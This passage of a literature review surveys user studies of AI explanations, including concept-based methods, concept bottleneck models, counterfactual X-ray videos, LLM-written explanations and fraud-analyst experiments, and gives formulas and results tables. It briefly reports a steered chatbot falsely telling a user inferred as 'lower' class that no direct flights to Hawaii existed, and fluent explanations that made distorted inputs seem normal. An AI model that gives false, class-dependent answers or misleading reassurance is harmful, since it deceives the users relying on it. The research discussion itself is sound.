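Each column of W is a direction that serves as a concept, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. For each concept, participants see the crops that contain the most of it, with heatmaps showing where it occurs. The table compares CRAFT with the best heatmap for each task and with ACE, an older method that groups similar image segments.

| Task | Best heatmap | ACE | CRAFT |
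|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, using the background | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Two families of leaves | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Kit fox or red fox, often misclassified | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, people trained with CRAFT predicted about 94% of the model's answers, compared with 62% for those trained without explanations. The model's flaw was relying on the background, as in the railway study. But a crop can show only snow, whereas the railway images always showed a person in front of the background. Participants had to compare six pictures to notice that the background was repeated. Müller and Klausing argue that this difference explains why earlier studies were more encouraging. They distinguish features that fit in an isolated patch, like a watermark, from relational ones, like a person's distance from the tracks.

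That is plausible, but the tasks also differed. The utility score measures whether people notice what a model uses. A participant could learn that the model answers "wolf" when there is snow, and predict its answers almost perfectly, without thinking anything was wrong with the model. The railway ratings depend on whether people object to what the model uses.

The results with foxes suggest that explanations may not even help people notice what a model uses. Colin, Fel and colleagues thought heatmaps had failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image matter to the model but not what it detects there, and the important parts of the two species look alike. CRAFT was meant to show what the model detects, but its utility was below 1. *VisionLogic* (2025) reports a newer method with higher utility than both ACE and CRAFT, but the improvement was significant only for the tasks with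 huskies and wolves and with otters and beavers, not for the foxes.

Colin, Fel and colleagues also found no clear sign that more faithful heatmaps were more useful. The least useful heatmaps in the husky and leaf tasks had some of the best faithfulness scores. The heatmap methods also differed in other ways, such as how cluttered their heatmaps looked, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment like the one by Baer and colleagues.

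### Flaws nobody has named in advance

A reviewer at the bank would rarely be warned about the Hillside branch in advance. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how much such a warning matters. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers were normal, and others relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to the training images. The researchers warned only one of two groups of participants about possible signals of this kind.

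One of the explanations was *TCAV*, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that a person has chosen. The user supplies images that contain the concept, and a linear probe trained to pick them out gives the direction v. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is then

∇fₖ(h) · v

where h is the list of activations for an image and fₖ is the score for the class. A positive value means that a small step towards the concept raises the score. Other participants saw a heatmap, the most influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The table gives their median recommendations.

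| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject the flawed model conclusively, and it did so only when they had been given a warning. Müller and Klausing cite this study as one in which concept-based explanations helped people find biases, but it supports that claim only for people who already know what to look for.

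The median ratings are slightly more encouraging than that conclusion. Even without a warning, people with heatmaps or TCAV rated the flawed model a point below the normal one. The explanations may have raised some doubt without showing what was wrong. But a median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided reviewer might not stop a bad model.

TCAV depends on a warning because it can only test concepts that somebody supplies. Adebayo and colleagues also trained models to estimate age from X-rays of hands, including one that relied on a hospital tag in the image. When they tested only concepts for parts of the hand, they could not tell that model's scores from a normal model's. Discovering concepts automatically, as ACE does, doesn't necessarily help. Its method of dividing up an image isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and was ineffective for a striped pattern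 and a blurred background.

A reviewer who knows about the flaw and looks for the tag might reject a sound model because of a wrong explanation, since the heatmaps tended to highlight the tag even for models that did not use it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about unknown flaws and proposes a way to score explanation methods on their ability to reveal them. But a person may not see the necessary information even if an explanation contains it.

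### A stronger comparison

An explanation can look useful because people in the comparison group had little to work with. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, gave that group much more help. Their dataset, Two4Two, contains pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. Peeky's movable legs point inwards and Stretchy's point outwards. They made colour and block shape partly correlate with the kind of animal, then trained a classifier on these pictures. Because a program draws the pictures, the researchers could change one property at a time and measure its effect on the classifier.

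Participants judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. One group saw only a grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. Another group saw *counterfactuals*, which are altered versions of an image that change the model's answer. The classifier turns an image x into a code z = φ(x) and calculates its score as w·z + b. The function φ is exactly reversible, so the researchers could move the code along w and turn it back into a picture:

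x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

This adds α(w·w) to the score. For example, if w is (2, 1) and α is 0.4, the score rises by 2. A third group saw five automatically discovered concepts, with example images and highlighted regions. After exclusions, 192 of the 240 participants remained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation | All | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
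| Sorted grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid. They helped people recognise that the legs and colour mattered, but made them worse at ruling out the background. As the pictures changed, the background colour shifted by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant, although changing the background alone had no consistent effect on the classifier's score.

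The concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The highlights often covered the whole animal, so they could not show whether its colour, its shape or the position of its legs mattered. Leg position is also relational, because it only has meaning relative to the body. This supports Müller and Klausing's explanation more directly than their own ratings do, since Sixt and colleagues asked about each property separately. But these concepts correlated only weakly with the classifier's output (0.21 to 0.34), so better ones might have improved the result.

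The scoring of posture is also questionable. Sixt and colleagues counted block shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant because only shape moved the classifier's score in a reasonably consistent direction. But bending the animal changed the classifier's answer in 3.6% of cases, almost as often as changing the block shape did (3.9%), so participants who called posture relevant were not obviously wrong.

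The grid explains part of the difference from the husky study, where the comparison group studied 15 images with the model's answers, in no helpful order. If they had seen 50 images sorted by score, some of them might have noticed the snow, which would have reduced CRAFT's advantage. An analyst at the bank could likewise sort 50 payments by fraud score and notice, without any explanation of the model's features, that most of the highest-scoring ones came from Hillside accounts. The grid helps less with weaker patterns. Most participants who expected every picture to fit a rule missed the influence of colour, because both animals appeared in both colours.

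Sixt and colleagues asked about relevance rather than whether the model was fit for use, because participants in their pilot studies had judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. This observation is informal, but it fits the indifference in the railway study. Showing a reviewer a flawed feature may therefore not be enough to make them reject the model. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of its explanations separately, which would show whether people object when an accurate explanation reveals bad reasoning.

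## Decisions made with named concepts: accuracy, reliance and trust

In most of the studies so far, people predicted a model's answers or rated the model as a whole. A reviewer usually has the narrower job of deciding one case at a time with the model's answer on the screen. An explanation is useful for this if it helps the reviewer accept the model's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

### Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance

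Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measure both kinds of mistake as rates. Participants decide alone, see the answer of a simulated AI and its stated confidence, and then make a final decision. Only the cases in which the first decision differed from the AI's answer count:

over-reliance = share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to

under-reliance = share of the AI's right answers that the person does not switch to

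Suppose an analyst at the bank disagrees with the fraud model about 40 payments, and the model is right about 25 of them. The analyst switches to the model's answer on 15 of those 25 and on 6 of the 15 that the model got wrong. The analyst has then wrongly rejected the model's answer in 10 of 25 cases and wrongly accepted it in 6 of 15, so both rates are 0.4.

Participants also rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason reduced both kinds of mistake by showing arguments for the AI's answer when trust was low and arguments against it when trust was high.

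Many studies don't ask people for a decision before showing them the model's answer. If there are only two possible answers, anyone who makes a mistake on a case the model gets wrong has given the model's answer, so the error rate on those cases roughly measures over-reliance. But some of these people would have made the same mistake without help, so the study needs an unaided group for comparison.

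### The value of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the *behavioural value* of an explanation as the difference it makes to people's decisions. When accuracy is what matters, this is

behavioural value = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Both groups see the case and the model's answer, but only one sees the explanation. The explanation's value can be negative, because the group that sees it may make less accurate decisions. A bank could replace accuracy with a score that penalises missing a fraud more than blocking a legitimate customer.

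The framework compares this value with the most that anyone could gain. Suppose half the payments in a queue are fraudulent, so an analyst who blocks everything is right 50% of the time. An ideal analyst who drew every possible conclusion from the records would be right 90% of the time. The difference, 0.40, is the *theoretic value*. If real analysts are right 70% of the time without an explanation, they could still gain 0.20, which is the *human-complementary value*. If an explanation raises their accuracy to 75%, its behavioural value is 0.05, and three quarters of the available gain remains unrealized.

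Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the case and the model's answer cannot help an ideal analyst, who already has both. It can only help people who fail to use all the information in front of them. Researchers studying explanations should therefore choose tasks that people do badly without help, even though they have enough information to do them well.

They applied the framework to two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model had a behavioural value of 0.10, and showing similar reviews as examples had a value of 0.08. But highlighting random words had a value of 0.07, so a large part of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation had values between −0.02 and 0.01.

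For the hotel reviews, people without an explanation captured about a fifth of the theoretic value, or roughly 0.1. That left about 0.4, of which the best explanation captured a quarter. These figures are rounded, and the calculation assumes an ideal reader who knows exactly how every pattern in the text relates to deception, which no person does. For the product reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing that people had not already worked out, so researchers could have predicted the disappointing result from a pilot study without explanations.

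Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to features from a sparse autoencoder. The task was to decide whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, based on the model's most important features on a text. Three features contained nearly all the available information, but showing five raised accuracy by only 0.04. A language model made these decisions in place of people, so the result is weak evidence of how much people would have gained.

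### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) has named attributes built into it, so nobody has to find a label for its features afterwards. One part, g, estimates from the input x whether each concept is present. A second part, f, computes the answer from those estimates alone:

c = g(x) and y = f(c)

A user who thinks the model has misjudged a concept can change that concept's value and see whether the answer changes. This is called an *intervention*.

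Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a CBM that distinguishes two species of sparrow. A striped chest, a white throat and a crested head count towards the Savannah sparrow. Plain sides and a warm-coloured chest and eyebrow count towards Le Conte's sparrow. Each concept has a value between −1 (absent) and 1 (present), and the probability of a Savannah sparrow is

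p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁c₁ + … + w₆c₆

In their illustration, the model fails to detect a bird's striped chest and predicts the wrong species. Suppose the three Savannah concepts each have a weight of 1 and the other three each have a weight of −1. The model gives the Savannah concepts values of −0.6 for striped chest, 0.8 for white throat and −0.5 for crested head, and gives the others values of 0.3 for plain sides, −0.1 for warm chest and −0.2 for warm eyebrow. Then s is −0.3 and p is 0.43, so the model predicts "Le Conte's". A user who can see the stripes clicks on "striped chest", which sets its value to 1. Now s is 1.3 and p is 0.79, so the prediction changes to "Savannah".

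The click sets the concept to its maximum, so a user's correction usually counts for more than the model's own detection. The screen also shows only whether each concept was detected, so the model can give different answers for two birds with the same concepts on the screen, as the instructions warned participants.

A bottleneck does not guarantee that its labels match what the detectors learned. Bogani and colleagues changed the names to make them easier to understand, and at least two of the six labels ended up describing something else. The detector labelled "crested head" had learned from birds annotated as having a brown crown, and the one labelled "warm-coloured eyebrow" from birds annotated as having a buff nape (the back of the neck).

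### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested CBMs as decision aids with 705 people. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people classified photographs of the two sparrows. The email concepts included time pressure, a request to open an attachment and a request for a reply. Each participant had one of four kinds of support:

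- no AI;
- the model's answer only;
- the answer with a fixed display of the six concepts;
- the answer with the same display and the ability to change the concepts.

Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right on eight and wrong on two. Participants didn't learn whether their answers were correct, but the five most accurate people in each group received a £5 bonus.

Since each person saw eight items of one kind and two of the other, overall accuracy A is related to accuracy when the model is right (R) and when it is wrong (W):

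A = 0.8R + 0.2W

The published text gives A and W for two of the email groups, so R is calculated as (A − 0.2W)/0.8. It gives A and R for all the sparrow groups, so W is calculated as (A − 0.8R)/0.2. An asterisk marks these calculated figures, and all figures are percentages.

| Task | Support | All items | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | None | 76 | – | – |
| Emails | Answer only | 81 | 88* | 55 |
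| Emails | Fixed concepts | 83 | 87* | 68 |
| Emails | Adjustable concepts | 83 | – | – |
| Sparrows | None | 73 | 74 | 69* |
| Sparrows | Answer only | 79 | 85 | 55* |
| Sparrows | Fixed concepts | 82 | 90 | 50* |
| Sparrows | Adjustable concepts | 83 | 89 | 60 |

The formula gives 59 for the last row, close to the published 60. Rounding could change the other derived sparrow figures by up to 4.5 points and the derived email figures by less than one. Bogani and colleagues also dropped one email because of an error, which changes the email figures by a similarly small amount.

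With emails, when the model was wrong, accuracy was 13 points higher with the fixed concepts than with the answer only, which added 2.6 points to overall accuracy. Slightly lower accuracy on the other items took off 0.6, leaving the observed gain of two points. With sparrows, the fixed concepts added four points to overall accuracy through items the model got right and took off about one through items it got wrong. Adjustable concepts added about three points through items the model got right and one through items it got wrong.

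The concepts apparently made people more sceptical of the model in the email study and mostly more willing to follow it in the sparrow study. But the statistical evidence for this difference is weak, because the 13-point gain only just reached significance (p = 0.047) and neither concept display was significantly better overall than the answer alone in either study.

Copying the model's answer every time would have scored 80%. People who saw only the answer scored about the same, at 81% and 79%, while those who saw concepts scored slightly higher, at 82% or 83%.

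In the sparrow study, unaided people were right on about 69% of the items that the model got wrong, a higher share than in any group with AI support. By the rough measure above, over-reliance was 45% with the answer only, 50% with fixed concepts and 40% with adjustable ones, but unaided people also got about 31% of these items wrong. None of the differences from the unaided group was significant after correction for multiple tests. In the email study, the regression results suggest that unaided people did about as well on the model's errors as people with fixed concepts. The concept display may therefore have offset the harm from seeing a wrong answer without making people more accurate than they would have been alone.

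The researchers also excluded 38% of the participants in the sparrow study, mostly for failing attention checks, and 130 of the 196 who failed a check were in the unaided group. The unaided participants who remained may have been unusually careful, in which case the study understates how much the AI helped.

### Why corrections helped with sparrows only

Participants used the controls broadly as intended. They changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correctly detected ones for emails, and 33% and 5% for sparrows. Accuracy on sparrows was higher when people had changed a concept (88%) than when they had not (79%), but accuracy on emails was about the same (82% and 83%).

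Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when people find the task difficult and can easily check the concepts. Participants were often highly confident about the emails, and the email concepts were more subjective than the bird concepts. Two of the researchers marked the concepts by hand and agreed on 90% of their judgements for birds and 74% for emails.

The models themselves may also explain the difference. When the dataset's concept annotations replaced the models' own estimates, the sparrow model's accuracy on the 59 test images rose from 81% to 100%, but the email model's rose only from 92.3% to 93%. Almost all of the email model's mistakes came from the step from concepts to answer, so even a participant who corrected every concept would usually have left a wrong answer unchanged. The perfect sparrow score is partly artificial, because the dataset gives every bird of a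 species the same concept values.

### People who never used the controls

In both studies, about a third of the people who could change the concepts never did (36% for emails and 35% for sparrows). Excluding these people raises the group's accuracy on sparrows from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues conclude that active use is crucial.

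They attribute the rise mainly to better performance on the items the model gets wrong, where accuracy goes from 60% to 65%. But the model gets four times as many items right as wrong, so the two-point rise on the items it gets right, from 89% to 91%, adds 1.6 points to the overall score, while the five-point rise on its errors adds one.

Self-selection is a more serious problem. People who choose to use the controls may be more motivated, and motivated people would probably do better with any support. The overall figures imply that the 30 people who never used the controls scored about 77%. The group that saw only the answer presumably included similar people, but nobody can identify them and remove them from the comparison.

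Random assignment allows a fairer estimate. The groups with fixed and adjustable concepts saw the same display, so the one-point difference between them estimates the effect of offering the controls. If the controls made no difference to people who ignored them, the effect on the 65% who used them was 1/0.65, or about 1.5 points. Those people scored four points more than the group with fixed concepts, so most of that gap would come from differences in who chose to use the controls. Rounding alone could put the true effect on those people anywhere from zero to about three points.

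Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because removing the same kind of people from the email study did not produce a comparable improvement. But their regressions do show some improvement for emails. The odds ratio for a correct answer, compared with the unaided group, rose from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for sparrows. Motivation may also matter more with unfamiliar birds, because identifying them depends mostly on looking carefully at the picture.

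### Trust did not rise

Average trust, measured with eight questions at the end, did not differ significantly between the three groups with AI support in either study. People who had used the controls gave lower ratings on one question, about whether the system could do better than a novice. Their median ratings on a seven-point scale were 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 for people who saw only the answer. The lower ratings may be a reasonable reaction to finding mistakes in the concepts.

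In the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues also examined whether mistaken concepts led people to reject correct answers. With the fixed display, the odds of accepting a correct answer fell by 28% for each wrong concept, but they did not fall when people could adjust the concepts. The difference between the two displays was significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant on its own, so the result needs testing in a larger study. If it holds up, the controls may be useful mainly because they let people reject a wrong concept and still accept the answer.

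### Blackjack players and skin specialists

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested CBMs earlier with 104 blackjack players and 12 skin specialists in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. The blackjack model used concepts such as the total value of the player's cards to suggest a move. One version chose the right move 98.9% of the time. Another version misread some cards and chose the right move 81.3% of the time.

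Players who saw the concepts were more accurate than those who saw only the suggested move, at 91.0% versus 84.6% with the better model and 81.4% versus 78.1% with the worse one. The combined difference was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), though each group had only 13 people. Changing the concepts brought no significant further gain, and 29 of the 52 players who could change them never did.

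Furby and colleagues report signs of over-trust. Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had changed a concept and 77.1% of the others, but were not significantly more accurate on those moves. However, a move counted as agreement if it matched any answer the model had given, before or after the player's changes. Players who kept changing concepts had more answers to match, and could also change concepts until the model's answer matched a move they had already chosen. Agreement with the model's first answer was nearly the same whether or not players had changed a concept (76.7% and 77.1%).

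The skin specialists diagnosed ten images, on which the model was 70% accurate. They agreed with its first answer 81.8% of the time when they did not adjust the concepts and 65.6% of the time when they did. Furby and colleagues conclude that adjusting the concepts brought trust closer to the model's accuracy. But specialists may have adjusted the concepts when a diagnosis already looked wrong, which would produce the same pattern.

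Agreement rates also don't show which of the model's answers people accepted. Overall, the specialists were right 78.3% of the time and agreed with the model's first answer 77.5% of the time. If they always chose one of the two possible diagnoses, these figures imply they were right on about 90% of the images the model got right and about half of those it got wrong. The study had no group working without the model, so the specialists and the model may have been wrong on the same images just because those images were hard.

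The corrections mostly made the concepts more accurate, but not the model's answers. The main exception was the worse blackjack model, whose mistakes came from misread cards. This fits the contrast between emails and sparrows, since correcting a concept can only fix an answer that was wrong because of that concept.

### Fluent explanations of predictions

Two studies from 2026 tested explanations written as ordinary prose. The explanations gave reasons for a prediction using known facts about the case, such as a student's study time or last week's electricity use, and did not explain latent features.

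In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether students would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). An extremely persuasive one did not clearly increase reliance, and it made people slower. In an exploratory analysis, reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones, even though people received feedback after every decision. This would explain why accuracy stayed the same.

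Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, reach a similar conclusion, but two language models made all the decisions in their study. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without a written summary of which inputs had influenced the forecast. In one test, some summaries came from a different week and so described the wrong forecast:

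| Summary | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Correct | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| From another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly. Confidence was significantly higher with the correct summary than with no summary. It was also higher with the wrong summary, but not quite significantly (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues infer that text raises confidence regardless of its content, which is plausible but rests on small differences.

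The largest effect was harmful. When the researchers fed the forecasting model unrealistic past values, the judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without a summary and only 15% with one. The summaries described the distorted inputs accurately, but their fluent prose made the inputs seem normal. Natural language autoencoders also produce fluent descriptions, which are often false, so they could mislead readers similarly, but these studies did not test that.

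### Showing users what a chatbot represents

A chatbot has no bottleneck of named concepts, but a probe can read some of the user's attributes from its activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a system that uses such probes to show users their apparent age, gender, education and social class beside the conversation. It gives a percentage for each attribute and updates the display as the conversation goes on.

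To train the probes, Chen and colleagues had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education or class. They then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained a linear probe on the activations at its last word. The best probes correctly identified the attributes in 94% to 98% of new conversations of the same kind. Because the unfinished sentence prompts a guess, these probes may detect something that the chatbot would not otherwise use.

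Users can also set an attribute themselves, and the system then steers the chatbot along a probe's direction. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for this steering on the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. A language model compared pairs of replies produced with opposite settings, such as older adult and adolescent, and correctly matched each reply to its setting for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one disturbing case, the chatbot mentioned direct flights when asked about travel to Hawaii, but claimed that there were none after the researchers set the user's class to "lower".

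Nineteen people tried the dashboard, most of them students or researchers with a background in science or technology. They appreciated seeing the chatbot's internal state, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. The study was designed to gather reactions to a prototype, so it is better evidence that people want such a display than that they make better decisions with it.

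Later work focused on the chatbot rather than the user. *Neural Transparency* (2025) introduced a static chart of a customised chatbot's traits, predicted from the instructions its creator has written. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), the chart changes during the conversation. It shows six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear).

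To find a direction v for each trait, Karny and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations when it showed the opposite of the trait from its average activations when it showed the trait. The score for a new message is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where a is the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot replies. If v is (2, 0) and a is (3, 4), the score is 6/4, or 1.5. In a check on prompts written to produce each trait at a level from 1 to 10, the scores followed the requested level closely, explaining at least 90% of the variance for every trait.

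The researchers then ran a randomised study with 246 people, who predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions and judged it after a conversation. Both the static and the changing chart improved these judgements, by about a third of a standard deviation, and reduced overconfidence. The changing chart was better than the static one by a similar amount. This is direct evidence that ordinary users can learn something from a display of internal activations. However, participants judged the chatbot's traits rather than deciding whether to accept particular answers, so the study did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance.

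## Expert reviewers of scans, payments and accounts

Most participants in the studies so far were crowd workers, students or other lay people. Exceptions include five medical experts who tested labels and 12 skin specialists who could correct a model's concepts. Experts may use explanations differently from lay people. A radiologist knows what a tumour looks like, so they can object when a model has reacted to something else. But a fraud analyst may already have noticed everything an explanation points to.

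### Chest X-rays that change with the prediction

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, explain a classifier's prediction with a short video in which the X-ray changes until the classifier is less sure of the disease. They use an autoencoder with encoder E and decoder D, which they train separately from the classifier f. If z = E(x) is the code of an X-ray x, the altered code and picture are

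z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z and x_λ = D(z_λ)

The derivative gives the rate at which the prediction rises as each entry of the code increases. A negative λ therefore moves the code in the direction that lowers the prediction fastest, and the decoder turns each new code into a frame of the video. Suppose the code is (1, 3), the prediction is 0.8 and the derivative is (0.3, 0.1). Setting λ to −3 changes the code to (0.1, 2.7) and lowers the prediction by about 3 × (0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.3, to about 0.5.

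The same calculation on pixels would usually alter the classifier's prediction with changes too small to see. The decoder prevents this because it can only produce pictures that resemble the X-rays it was trained on, but this also limits what the video can show. When Cohen and colleagues passed X-rays with a disease through the autoencoder without changing the code, the predictions fell by 0.12 on average, apparently because the autoencoder discards some of the evidence that the classifier uses.

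Two radiologists, one with two years of experience and one with 12, assessed 240 X-rays in which the classifier had detected one of six conditions. Half of these predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with three ordinary heatmaps and once with the video and a heatmap made from it. They rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. With the video, their confidence was 0.15 points higher for true positives (p = 0.01) and 0.04 points higher for false positives (p = 0.57).

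A good explanation should lower confidence in false positives, and Cohen and colleagues had expected the video to do so. The most important measure is the gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions, which grew by 0.11 points with the video. If each average covers 240 pairs of ratings, the published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.29, so the study doesn't clearly show that the video helped radiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones.

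*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter report on the same study, gives results for individual conditions. The video helped most with masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for true positives and fell by 0.15 for false ones. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small implanted device, for a mass, and the video showed the port shrinking. A radiologist can recognise that mistake immediately. But each condition had only 40 X-rays, and the best of six results is likely to be larger than the true effect.

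One radiologist also concluded that the classifier sometimes detected a pneumothorax (air around a lung) from the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. Lay participants tended to miss this kind of flaw without a warning. However, the radiologist was commenting on both kinds of explanation, so the conclusion can't be attributed specifically to the video. The radiologists rated only their confidence and whether the classifier was using the right feature. They made no diagnoses and never rated a prediction without an explanation.

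### Mammograms and heart tracings

Later medical studies also relied heavily on experts' ratings. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) presents a method that redraws a mammogram without its lesion. A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated the realism of 70 generated and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which, and often gave both kinds a middling 2 or 3. Six radiologists then assessed 100 generated images. Checking realism is useful because an obvious fault would distract a reader, but a realistic image can still misrepresent what the classifier responds to.

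In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians rated how much explanations had helped them understand a model. They rated attributions highest (0.74), followed by counterfactuals (0.55) and rules (0.52). In Baer and colleagues' study, ratings of people's own understanding were informative only when the explanations were fully correct.

*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) looks for directions in the latent code of a chest X-ray autoencoder that match conditions doctors already name. The method worked well for enlarged hearts but less well for small findings such as atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), partly because the autoencoder did not reproduce them accurately. Overall, the method did not beat its baseline.

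Electrocardiograms (ECGs) record the heart's electrical activity. In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) used 1.17 million ECGs from 189,542 patients to train a variational autoencoder of the kind Burgess and colleagues studied. They reduced each ECG to one typical heartbeat, so each latent feature corresponds to a gradual change in the heartbeat's shape. A second network connects the features to age, sex and the risk of dying within five years. A user can choose a higher age and see how the heartbeat changes.

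With age, for example, the main peaks became lower and the signal took longer to pass from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart. Cardiologists already knew of both changes, which makes the explanations plausible. But this agreement with textbooks doesn't show that cardiologists would make better decisions with the explanations, and it doesn't help them judge a feature that nobody has described before.

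Patlatzoglou and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. They predicted age from the features with a simple weighted sum, in which a reader can see each feature's effect, and with a neural network, which can combine features in ways that are hard to follow.

| Informative features | Average error in age, weighted sum | Average error in age, neural network |
|---|---|---|
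| 18 | 10.85 years | 9.71 years |
| 23 | 10.49 years | 9.29 years |
| 29 | 10.17 years | 8.93 years |
| 51 | 10.07 years | 8.52 years |

The network did better with 18 features than the weighted sum did with 51, which suggests the features are still partly entangled. More features improved both kinds of prediction but gave the reader more to learn. Adding another 2.2 million ECGs raised the number of informative features to 80, but Dang and colleagues recommend showing people no more than five sliders.

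### Professional fraud analysts

Studies of online payments offer better evidence about experts' decisions. But their explanations show how much input fields, such as the shipping address or the time since the last purchase, contributed to a model's output, rather than which features the model learned.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional analysts who reviewed payments to an online retailer. The analysts had to accept or decline only payments that the retailer's fraud model was uncertain about. They first reviewed 200 payments with the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they reviewed 300 payments with each of three attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. For these, the screen listed the six fields that had influenced the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they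 lowered it.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer, but made it more like the analysts' normal work:

- **Fraud rate.** Jesus and colleagues had chosen payments so that half were fraudulent. The new study kept the actual rate for such payments, about 15%.
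- **Options.** Analysts could also pass a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- **Controls.** Two new conditions showed explanations with randomly chosen fields or with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
- **Sample size.** There were 500 payments in each of the seven conditions.
- **Measure of success.** The main measure was the money lost through wrong decisions.

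Accuracy counts a wrongly blocked $10 sale and an approved $1,000 fraud as equal mistakes. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, the new measure, which they call *percent dollar regret*, is

regret = (0.8B + 3F) / 4L

where B is the total value of the legitimate payments that an analyst blocks, F the value of the frauds that the analyst approves, and L the value of all the legitimate payments. An approved fraud costs more than its value because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. A blocked sale costs less because the customer may pay another way. The 4 represents the sale itself plus future purchases worth three times as much.

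Suppose 100 payments of $100 each include 15 frauds. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time and has a regret of 4,500/34,000, or 13.2%. Another analyst, who catches ten of the frauds but blocks 15 legitimate payments, is right only 80% of the time but has a lower regret of 2,700/34,000, or 7.9%.

The table shows the results of both studies:

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds, 2024 | Regret, 2024 |
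|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
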